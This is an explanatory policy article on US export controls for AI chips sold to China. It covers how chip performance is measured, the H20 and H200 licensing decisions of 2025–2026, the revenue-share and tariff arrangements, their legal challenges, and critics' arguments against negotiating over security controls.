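# AI chip sales in US national security policy: commercial bargaining or strategic control

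## What are AI chips, and who decides where they may be sold?

AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the most powerful ones and have them made in allied countries, mainly by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China on national security grounds. In 2025, President Donald Trump's administration began allowing some of these sales again, in return for a share of the revenue and during trade talks with Beijing. Critics object that such sales are security decisions and should not be negotiable. Defenders reply that using American chips makes China dependent on them.

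### What the chips do

Most of the computation in a modern AI model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first made for video games, handles thousands at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs became the standard hardware for AI for this reason.

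AI chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve, which can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes little arithmetic compared with training, but a popular service has to answer millions of people all day. Training requires fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference speed often depends on the size of the memory and its bandwidth (how quickly data move between memory and processor), because the processor must keep fetching the model's numbers from memory. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked right beside the processor. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported in December 2026 that HBM is in short supply.

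US regulators measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula has a 2 because each step counts as two operations, and b is the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip works faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by b cancels most of that gain. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

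| Chip | Generation | TPP (approx.) | TPP relative to the H20 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 2,400 | 1 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,800 | 6.7 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | Blackwell | 56,000 | 23.6 | 270 GB | 8 TB/s |

The ratios and the B300's memory figure come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the other figures are Nvidia's published specifications. Hopper dates from 2022 and Blackwell from 2024. The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H200 but has more than four fifths of its memory bandwidth. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explained in July 2025 that this makes the H20 poorly suited to training large models but very good for inference.

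Developers train leading models on many chips at once, though, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, gives this as one reason Washington used to refuse China even older chips. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he points out that large numbers of lesser chips can form a data centre capable of training the most advanced models. The Chinese company Huawei already joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwells, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours selling. Using more chips takes more electricity and networking equipment, and the buyer has to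 be able to get enough chips. Chinese factories cannot make enough of them, as the lawyer Khawam stresses in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

For inference, twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users. A control based only on the performance of each chip doesn't account for how many are sold. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

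### How officials decide on a licence

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive. It did so most recently for goods with both civilian and military uses in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act has the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list controlled products and require an export licence, which is permission to send a given product to a given buyer abroad. The same body of law forbids BIS to collect a fee for considering or issuing a licence, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes.

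BIS and other agencies review each application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they deny the application unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the product, the buyer and the intended use without presuming an answer. Officials can approve or deny an application under either policy, and this discretion gives a president something to bargain with.

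The present system for AI chips dates from October 2022, when BIS began to require licences for chips bound for China that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which were much the same chips with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing the link-speed test with limits based on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the gaps partly to static criteria that allowed simple workarounds.

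In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests and the B300 fails both. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that

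- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer,
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States,
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers to keep out prohibited users, and
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

An application without these certifications is again subject to the presumption of denial. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that the cap, set at half of US shipments, would still let China buy up to 850,000 H200s (CNAS 2026). It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million in all, 85 percent of them to American customers.

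How officials use their discretion matters as much as the wording of the rules. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. A licence does not prove a sale. Records that a House committee released the same month show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

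### Fixed limits and moving limits

Behind the numbers lie two ideas of what a limit is for. Rhodium Group calls them "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale".

A freeze-in-place control sets a fixed performance limit, so that the permitted chips fall further behind the frontier each year. President Joe Biden's administration adopted this approach in 2022. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that September that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer sufficient, a remark that The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) treats as the signal of the coming controls. The new aim was as large a lead as possible. Simple arithmetic shows how a freeze produces one. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate a limit that matches the frontier today will stand at about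 one eleventh of it in five years. By 2025 the rules held exports to a level that Nvidia had passed in 2020. (In practice the Biden administration did more than freeze, since it tightened the limits as Nvidia found ways under them.)

A sliding-scale control raises the performance limit on exported chips as the buyer's own chips improve, so that permitted exports stay slightly ahead. It rests on an old principle of export control called foreign availability, which holds that there is little use in withholding what the buyer can already get elsewhere. The argument for it is that under a fixed limit, Huawei would take over the Chinese market once its chips reached that limit. Rhodium Group objects that if better Chinese chips oblige Washington to relax its controls, Beijing has one more reason to fund their development.

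The effect of a sliding scale also depends heavily on its benchmark. Moolenaar wanted to peg it to the best chip that China can make in commercial quantities. The administration seems to have had the best American chips in mind instead. Lutnick defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports of a plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. Neither measure accounts for what China can produce, so both can allow sales of chips well beyond anything the buyer has. The H200, for example, has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

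The January 2026 rule does not commit BIS to any scale of sales. But McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, fears the precedent it sets, because China could buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s if the same half-of-US-shipments formula were applied to Blackwell a year later.

### Controls to keep and controls to trade

Rhodium Group also distinguishes controls by purpose. Foundational controls are meant to contain China's chip and AI development, and policymakers intend to keep them. The limits on selling China the machinery for making advanced chips are the clearest example. Transactional controls are meant to be traded away for something in return. For example, in 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

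The H20 shows how hard it can be to tell strategic control from commercial bargaining. The administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and relented in July, and officials said only then that they had meant the ban as a bargaining chip all along. Lutnick linked the reversal to magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier assured the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Officials can restate their intentions afterwards, so a more reliable test is whether they lifted a control when the danger changed or when the other side made a concession.

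### Two questions in one debate

People arguing over these sales often conflate two separate questions: whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China, and whether Washington should bargain over the terms. Others answer each question on its own.

| Who | Sell? | Bargain over the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Yes | Yes, including 25% of the revenue |
| ITIF | Yes | No fee, though trade talks should secure access to the Chinese market |
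| Moolenaar's 2025 proposal | Only chips marginally better than China's own | No, a technical formula sets the limit |
| Chris McGuire | No | No |

ITIF does not quite fit its row. It objects to the fee, which it says burdens the companies that the sales are supposed to strengthen, but it is content to have chips on the agenda of a trade negotiation. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, agrees with McGuire in calling for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China. A government can also combine withholding the chips with bargaining over the ban, as the United States did with the H20 from April to July 2025, if the officials' later account is true. That combination can hardly last, because a government that keeps a ban in order to trade it away hopes to lift it.

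The two approaches to chip sales are usually labeled "transactional" and "strategic". Under a transactional approach, the government decides whether chips may be sold based on what the United States receives in return, such as money, trade concessions or investment. Under a strategic approach, it decides based on how sales affect security and relative capability, and the rules are not negotiable. Both critics and supporters of the sales call their own position strategic. BIS classed its January rule as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security", and Kessler said in the press release that selling the H200 under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). ITIF also argues that the sales take money from Chinese chipmakers and keep Chinese AI firms reliant on American technology.

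That strategic argument deserves an answer on its own terms, but it supports the sale and doesn't justify the government's charge. If American chips make Chinese developers dependent, they do so whether or not the Treasury takes a quarter of the revenue, and a charge that deters some buyers would weaken the effect. Even if bargaining is shown to damage the licensing system, that doesn't mean exports of the chips should be banned, since Moolenaar's formula would allow some sales without bargaining.

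## What has the United States traded for chip sales since 2025?

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China. Nine months later it opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200. In between, it asked chipmakers for 15 percent of their revenue, then for 25 percent, and bargained with Beijing over rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. Some of these steps were clearly exchanges, while for others the only sign of an exchange is the order of events.

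| Date | What the US government did | What it received or asked for | Evidence that one was for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales | Nothing at the time | Officials called the ban a bargaining chip only in July |
| July 2025 | Dropped controls on chip-design software | Chinese export licences for magnets | Strong: both were part of the trade talks |
| July 2025 | Promised to license the H20 | The same magnets, according to Lutnick | Weak: Bessent had denied it |
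| August 2025 | Licensed the H20 | 15% of the revenue | Strong: Trump's own account, though no regulation |
| December 2025 | Announced H200 sales | 25% | Strong for the money, inferred for any Chinese concession |
| January 2026 | Opened the H200 to case-by-case review | A 25% import tariff and conditions on the buyers | Inferred from how two documents fit together |
| From February 2026 | Licensed the H200 for about ten Chinese firms | The tariff on whatever shipped | Follows from the January terms |

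### Chips for magnets

On 9 April 2025, during a trade war with China, Nvidia received the order to stop selling the H20. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent the same day, and China had just added seven rare earths to its export control list, as Rhodium Group notes. BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and requires no published rule. Three months later, BIS had still not published a rule. An unpublished control is easy to withdraw and so convenient for bargaining. But a letter can also stop a shipment quickly, so the form of the order doesn't show what officials intended.

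Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived. Because of the letter, it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies that it no longer had buyers for.

*U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that by late May the US controls had spread to chip-design software, aircraft parts and chemicals. China, which supplies around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, had meanwhile suspended exports and told its companies to apply for licences, which threatened American car and defence manufacturers. Both governments then backed down, and in July the United States lifted the software controls in return for magnet licences. This is the best-documented swap between the two governments in this period, and it involved software rather than AI chips. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that BIS held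 back new controls on China during the tariff talks. Such concessions are hard to trace because they consist of rules that were never published.

The White House also agreed to allow H20 sales again in the same month. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the White House had assured it of licences. Lutnick's claim that the H20 was traded for magnets and Bessent's earlier denial can both be true, because Bessent spoke right after talks with China in London and chips may have entered the bargain later. But the software controls had already given China a reason to release the magnets, so the H20 would have been an extra concession for something the United States was getting anyway. Huang's meeting with Trump could also explain the timing, and Rhodium Group credits Nvidia's persuasion as well as Chinese pressure. The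 case that H20s were swapped for magnets therefore rests only on Lutnick's statement and the timing.

Even on Lutnick's account, the United States gained little that it did not already have in March. Before the tariff war, Nvidia legally sold H20s to China and American firms bought Chinese magnets. Each government restricted its exports in the spring and allowed them again in the summer, but American firms now needed licences from Beijing to get the magnets.

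### Fifteen percent of the H20

Nvidia had received its assurances in July, and on 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of what they earned in China from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for export licences. Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), three Democratic members of the House, asked him to reverse the arrangement in a letter that quoted his account of the negotiation: "I want you to pay us as a country something". His reason was that he was granting the company a release.

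This was an explicit exchange of licences for money, but it is less clear what the money bought. Ray Wang, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Gordon that the 15 percent was an add-on to licences that the administration had already promised as part of its truce with Beijing. If Wang and Lutnick are both right, the administration traded the same licences twice, to China for magnets and to Nvidia for cash. Bessent called the arrangement "the model and the beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries.

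The deal then made little progress. In mid-August, Fortune (2025) described it as still theoretical, with the Commerce Department working out the legal details. At the end of the month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) also reported that Nvidia had warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors who did not have to pay.

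Sales were also tiny. Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licences in the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report for the year to January 2026. Fifteen percent of that is about $9 million, and it remains unclear whether Nvidia paid even that.

### Twenty-five percent of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. He had met Xi Jinping, China's president, at a summit that autumn, and Huang had spent months lobbying for the sales. Trump openly demanded the fee, but any link between the H200 and something Xi offered at the summit is a guess based on the sequence of events.

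The government carried out the announcement in January 2026 through a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on licences, which contains no charge, and a separate presidential proclamation on payments. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and expected it to bring in about 100 more applications a year. The rule's main conditions are a cap at half of US sales, checks on customers and testing in the United States. The details of these conditions affect how many chips companies can export and to whom.

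The cap is half the total processing performance of all the chips of a given model that the exporter has shipped to American users since the model went on sale. The allowance for the H200 therefore grows only while Americans keep buying it, and Nvidia has been moving production to newer generations. The exporter must also certify that it won't divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.

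The rules bar sales to military and intelligence users and for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese cloud company can rent out chips without moving them, so the exporter must list the remote users it expects from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The cloud company must also promise not to share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the learned numbers that make up the model) with anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Critics doubt that BIS can check much of this from Washington.

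The laboratory may test a sample from each batch if it picks the sample itself. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, but doesn't examine how the buyer will use them.

Only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau qualify for case-by-case review. Chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

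Taken alone, the BIS rule could look like strategic control, because its conditions on supply and customers bear on security and a government might impose them without wanting anything in return. Routing the chips through the United States for testing is harder to explain on security grounds, since an American laboratory could presumably have tested them in Taiwan, but it makes much more sense given the tariff.

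### From licences to a halt

In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a licence to sell small numbers of H200 chips to named Chinese customers. When Nvidia filed its annual report soon afterwards, it had sold none and did not know whether China would allow any imports. More licences followed in May. The government eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia delivered far fewer chips than the hundreds of thousands the licences covered. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

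Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), published during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, describes fears of another trade while the two presidents were meeting, though neither side had announced one. Senate Democrats used the visit to press for votes on bills that would tighten the controls. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman answered that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history, and that the Democrats had stood by while Biden let critical technologies go overseas. Biden had allowed Nvidia to sell China some chips, including the H20, but not for a share of the revenue.

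On 17 November Nvidia ended the sales, at least for now. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. She gave no reason, though Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200.

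### What the 25 percent is worth

That quarter gives a rough idea of what the government stood to earn. Suppose that the whole $2.4 billion came from H200s, and that these entered the United States at the price the Chinese customers paid:

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter. The charge would equal about 0.5 percent of that revenue, and the Chinese sales made up about 2 percent.

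The true figure may be lower because the tariff applies to the chips' value at import, which can be less than their final price, and because "Hopper products" may include chips other than the H200. Nvidia told investors that any H200 shipped under the programme would incur the tariff, so the government probably collected a good part of what was due, but the amount remains unclear.

Six hundred million dollars in revenue is about a hundredth of one percent of the more than $5 trillion the US government takes in each year. If the H200 affects security at all, for better or worse, that effect would easily outweigh the money. The revenue is therefore a poor reason to allow the sales, and the administration has to justify them on other grounds.

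### Can the government charge for an export licence?

The 15 percent faces two legal obstacles. The Constitution's Export Clause bars the government from taxing goods "exported from any State". The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), bans fees in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

The Export Clause forbids taxes but allows user fees, which pay for a government service. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that courts tell the two apart by considering whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matches the service. A share of revenue depends on value by definition, and 15 percent of a company's sales is unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing an application. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thinks the arrangement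 is probably unconstitutional and points out that the Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. Sánchez and colleagues cite *United States v. IBM*, the 1996 case in which the Court struck down a federal tax on insurance for exports.

One possible defence, which Clark Packard, a trade specialist at Cato, described to Reason (2025), is that the clause restrains Congress, whereas the president imposed this charge. But as Packard acknowledges, the power to tax belongs to Congress. A president therefore needs a statute to levy a tax, and Trump had none for the 15 percent charge.

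A better argument is that the H20s travelled to China from Taiwan, so a court might hold that they were never "exported from any State". Dong concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the matter. But this defence would not help against the fee ban, which applies to the licence application wherever the goods ship from.

The statute makes no exception for companies that pay willingly, as Nvidia and AMD arguably did. Peter Harrell, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he did not expect the two companies to sue, because they had "agreed" to the deal. He expected other exporters to sue eventually if such fees became routine. He was predicting lawsuits more than defending the charge.

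Harrell's main worry is that a government that earns money from licences has a reason to issue some that damage national security "because they want the cash". This risk looks remote so far, because $9 million, or even $600 million, is only a slight temptation, and the money goes to the Treasury rather than to the BIS officials who review the applications. The risk would matter more if the administration extended the model to other industries, as Bessent proposed.

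### The detour through the United States

Under the January terms, an H200 made in Taiwan for a customer in China must pass through the United States, though there is no commercial reason to send it there. BIS will consider only exports from the United States and requires the chips to be tested there. Customs officers charge 25 percent of the chips' value on arrival, before the chips go to the laboratory and then to China.

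The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets out the terms of the tariff. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector, along with any other use that the Commerce Secretary considers helpful to the domestic industry. That leaves chips "not intended for use in the United States", as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* puts it. Trump also ruled out drawback, the refund of import duty that a company can often claim when it re-exports goods. With drawback, the tariff would have raised almost nothing, because most of the chips that incur it are re-exported.

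In theory, this arrangement avoids each objection to the 15 percent. The Constitution forbids duties on exports but allows them on imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, so he can claim authority from Congress. And because the charge is collected at customs, BIS can say it charges no fee for a licence.

Dong is not persuaded by any of these arguments. She argues that the government has only changed where exporters pay the licence fee, since they must still pay to get a licence. Trump made that reading easier to defend when he said the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

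She also doubts that Section 232 covers a tariff like this one. The stated threat to security is that the United States relies on foreign factories and fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Yet the tariff exempts nearly every chip that Americans will use and falls on those bound for China. According to the proclamation, the tariff is the first phase of a larger plan, with broader tariffs to follow after trade negotiations, and the government did not want to make American data centres more expensive in the meantime. That is a sensible reason to exempt domestic users, but it does not explain how taxing chips that pass through on their way to China would make the United States less reliant on foreign factories.

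Routing the chips through the United States may have worsened the Export Clause problem. The government could defend the H20 deal by arguing that those chips shipped from Taiwan, but an H200 leaves for China from an American state. Dong compares the tariff to a stamp tax on marine insurance policies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Thames & Mersey*. The tax did not fall on the exported goods themselves, but the Court held that insuring a voyage was an integral part of exporting. A stop at American customs is now an integral part of exporting an H200 to China. The government can reply that the duty falls due on entry, whatever happens to the chips later, but Dong argues that the Court judges a tax by its "practical operation" and not by its label.

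Dong has the stronger argument on the Export Clause, because an import duty that exempts nearly everything that stays in the country is hard to describe as anything but a charge on exports. Whether the duty is lawful under Section 232 is less certain, since Trump can cite a statute for it, which he could not do for the 15 percent.

### Who could take it to court

The Export Control Reform Act makes a lawsuit difficult because it exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and they can intervene when an agency plainly violates a clear and specific prohibition. Dong thinks the fee ban is specific enough. Earlier plaintiffs who challenged BIS's authority could not identify such a prohibition.

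She lists many possible plaintiffs. Cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can now buy their own chips. American AI developers face stronger Chinese competitors, and American chip buyers may wait longer or pay more for their orders. Huawei competes directly with Nvidia for Chinese customers. States such as California could claim lost revenue, because a charge that lowers Nvidia's profit also lowers its state tax bill.

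Most of those who could sue have a reason not to. Nvidia agreed to the terms, and its Chinese customers would rather pay the extra 25 percent than risk losing the chips. In January 2026, Dong was still calling for someone to bring a case.

A court victory would not necessarily stop the sales either. A rival who claims harm from the licences would have to show that Trump would not have granted them without the payment, and his own remarks are the best evidence of that. A state or a Chinese buyer could challenge only the charge, so a win for either would remove the 25 percent charge but leave the licences in place.

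## Why do critics say chip sales should not be negotiable?

Some of the critics' arguments against the chip deals apply only to the bargaining, while others apply to any sale of the chips to China.

| Argument | Who makes it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A price signals that security limits are for sale | Raja Krishnamoorthi | Bargaining |
| A government that earns from licences has a reason to grant them | Peter Harrell, John Moolenaar | Charging a fee |
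| Trading one control invites pressure on the others | Rush Doshi, Zongyuan Zoe Liu | Bargaining |
| Allies will not give up sales for a control that Washington may sell | Chris McGuire | Mostly selling, though a fee makes it worse |
| Nobody can recall a delivered chip | Jessica Brandt | Selling chips, but not renting them out |
| The chips matter too much to weigh against revenue | Jake Sullivan, Matt Pottinger, McGuire | Selling in large numbers |
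| Nobody can enforce the conditions of sale | Janet Egan and James Sanders, McGuire | Selling on conditions |

### A price on a security limit

Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, criticised the 15 percent deal in August 2025. He told Export Compliance Daily that if the sales endanger national security, the government should prohibit them and not make money from them. Charging for a licence, he said, signals to China and to allies that American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee". The objection to charging also holds if the chips are harmless, because BIS then has no reason to require a licence.

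The dilemma is too simple, because most licensing decisions concern sales that carry some risk. A government could charge for sales with a tolerable risk to discourage them, as it might tax pollution. The H200 tariff has a little of this effect. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, points out in CSIS's *Export Controls* that it gives Nvidia a reason to put American customers first. But such a charge should rise with the risk, whereas Trump explained the 15 percent by saying he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something.

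The signal also undercuts what American officials used to tell other governments. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that Beijing had long accused Washington of using export controls for economic leverage, and that Washington had consistently denied it. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Krishnamoorthi and his colleague Gregory Meeks wrote that Lutnick and Bessent had called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip", which contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony to Congress.

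The harm that a signal does is hard to measure. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that letting "political whim" decide what to ban was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, was more hopeful and expected the backlash to discourage any further weakening of the controls, but Trump announced the H200 sales four months later.

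### The government as a seller

According to Axios (2025), Moolenaar, a Republican, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses" for technology that improves China's AI. Harrell raises the same objection, though the sums so far have been too small to create much incentive.

The reverse danger, which gets less attention, is that a government that can charge for licences may also withhold them from useful, low-risk sales until the company pays. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, points this out and thinks it invites corruption on both sides. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, described both dangers when he said that the deal "seems like bribery or blackmail, or both", as quoted in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025).

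The H20 deal looks more like blackmail. According to the Tax Policy Center, the administration announced in July that it would approve the sales but delayed the licences. Huang agreed to the 15 percent on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. If officials had already judged the sales acceptable in July, the delay did not improve security.

The licensing records for the H200 and similar chips are harder to interpret. BIS approved about 879,000 chips, only about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to send, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Officials who wanted the money badly would presumably have approved more. But Egan and Sanders had estimated in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the January rule would allow China the equivalent of about 890,000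 H200s in all, so BIS may have approved nearly everything its own cap permitted.

### Inviting pressure

Doshi, who directs CFR's work on China strategy, thinks Beijing has learned which threats make Washington yield. In CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a briefing from the day after the H200 announcement, he said that China's rare earth restrictions made Washington back down in the spring of 2025, so Beijing tried the same thing in the autumn, just before Trump met Xi in Busan. In his account, refusing American chips also worked. After China turned down the H20, American companies went back to the White House for permission to sell something better, and the H200 followed. Liu, who studies China at CFR, adds that each retreat reduces the leverage of future controls.

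The critics' argument is much like the case against paying ransoms. A government that never pays may lose some hostages, but it gives kidnappers less reason to take more. The policy works only if kidnappers believe the government will refuse to pay, and a few exceptions are enough to convince them otherwise.

Doshi's own facts, though, make the chip sales a poor example of bargaining. He says the H200 decision was "not part of a quid pro quo". China had already agreed to buy soybeans and sell minerals, and Trump released the chip weeks later, largely because of lobbying at home. Doshi also says China had not asked for the H20 and thanked Washington for the unprompted gesture. If he is right, the United States got nothing from China in return for allowing either sale, and a harder bargainer would have done better.

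Pressure did work when Washington lifted its controls on chip-design software in exchange for magnets. But those controls were only a few weeks old, and Washington had imposed them in retaliation for China's own restrictions.

American car and defence manufacturers would still have needed magnets if Washington had refused to bargain over chips. Washington would have had to offer something else or go without them. Some concessions from other countries are worth having for security reasons, and a rule against all bargaining would forbid those trades along with the bad ones.

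### Had Washington never bargained before?

Schumer called Trump the first president to negotiate away export controls. Khawam, more carefully, calls it a "long-standing U.S. position" that national security controls are not up for negotiation. That fairly describes what officials said, but their actions were less consistent.

The closest precedent is the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, during Trump's first term. In 2017 ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned it from buying American components for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without them and soon halted its main operations. In May, Trump said that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and linked a reprieve to the trade deal he was negotiating with Xi. The ban ended in July, after ZTE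 agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS.

That settlement, seven years before the H20 deal, involved a payment and a presidential intervention, with a trade negotiation in the background. Doshi told the CFR briefing that Trump had offered to lift controls on both ZTE and Huawei to protect the trade deal, and partly as a favour to Xi. But the ZTE ban punished one company for lying, and governments often settle such penalties for money. The limits on AI chips rest on a claim that the chips themselves are dangerous in Chinese hands. The ZTE case is therefore good evidence that Washington had bargained over an export ban before, but weaker evidence that it had treated a technical limit as negotiable.

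During the détente of the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ease the Cold War, some American decisions on export licences depended on Soviet conduct as well as on what the equipment could do. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, made trade depend on Soviet conduct in other areas, a policy he called linkage. The Nixon administration held back licences for American equipment for a huge truck plant on the Kama River, and began granting them in 1971 as arms talks made progress. In 1978 Jimmy Carter refused a licence for a Sperry Univac computer for the Soviet news agency TASS, in protest at the trials of dissidents.

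Schumer's claim is therefore historically wrong, although no exporter in these cases gave the government a share of its sales. The history also does not show that bargaining was wise. For example, Soviet troops later drove Kama River trucks into Afghanistan.

### What allies have to give up

China cannot easily make its own advanced chips because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of the machines that produce them. McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, told the CFR briefing that the allies had at first objected that if they stopped selling China the machines, China would buy the finished chips from American companies. In October 2022, the United States responded by restricting its own companies' sales to China first. Alan Estevez, then in charge of BIS, called this a "down payment", The Wire China reports, and by the end of January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese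 governments had agreed to follow.

McGuire argues that selling the chips revives the allies' old complaint, and that what he calls "kickback arrangements" make Washington's security arguments harder to take seriously. The complaint applies to any sale, whether or not the government gets paid. A Dutch company that has given up Chinese customers loses just as much whether Nvidia sells its chips in China for free-market reasons or the Treasury takes a quarter of the proceeds.

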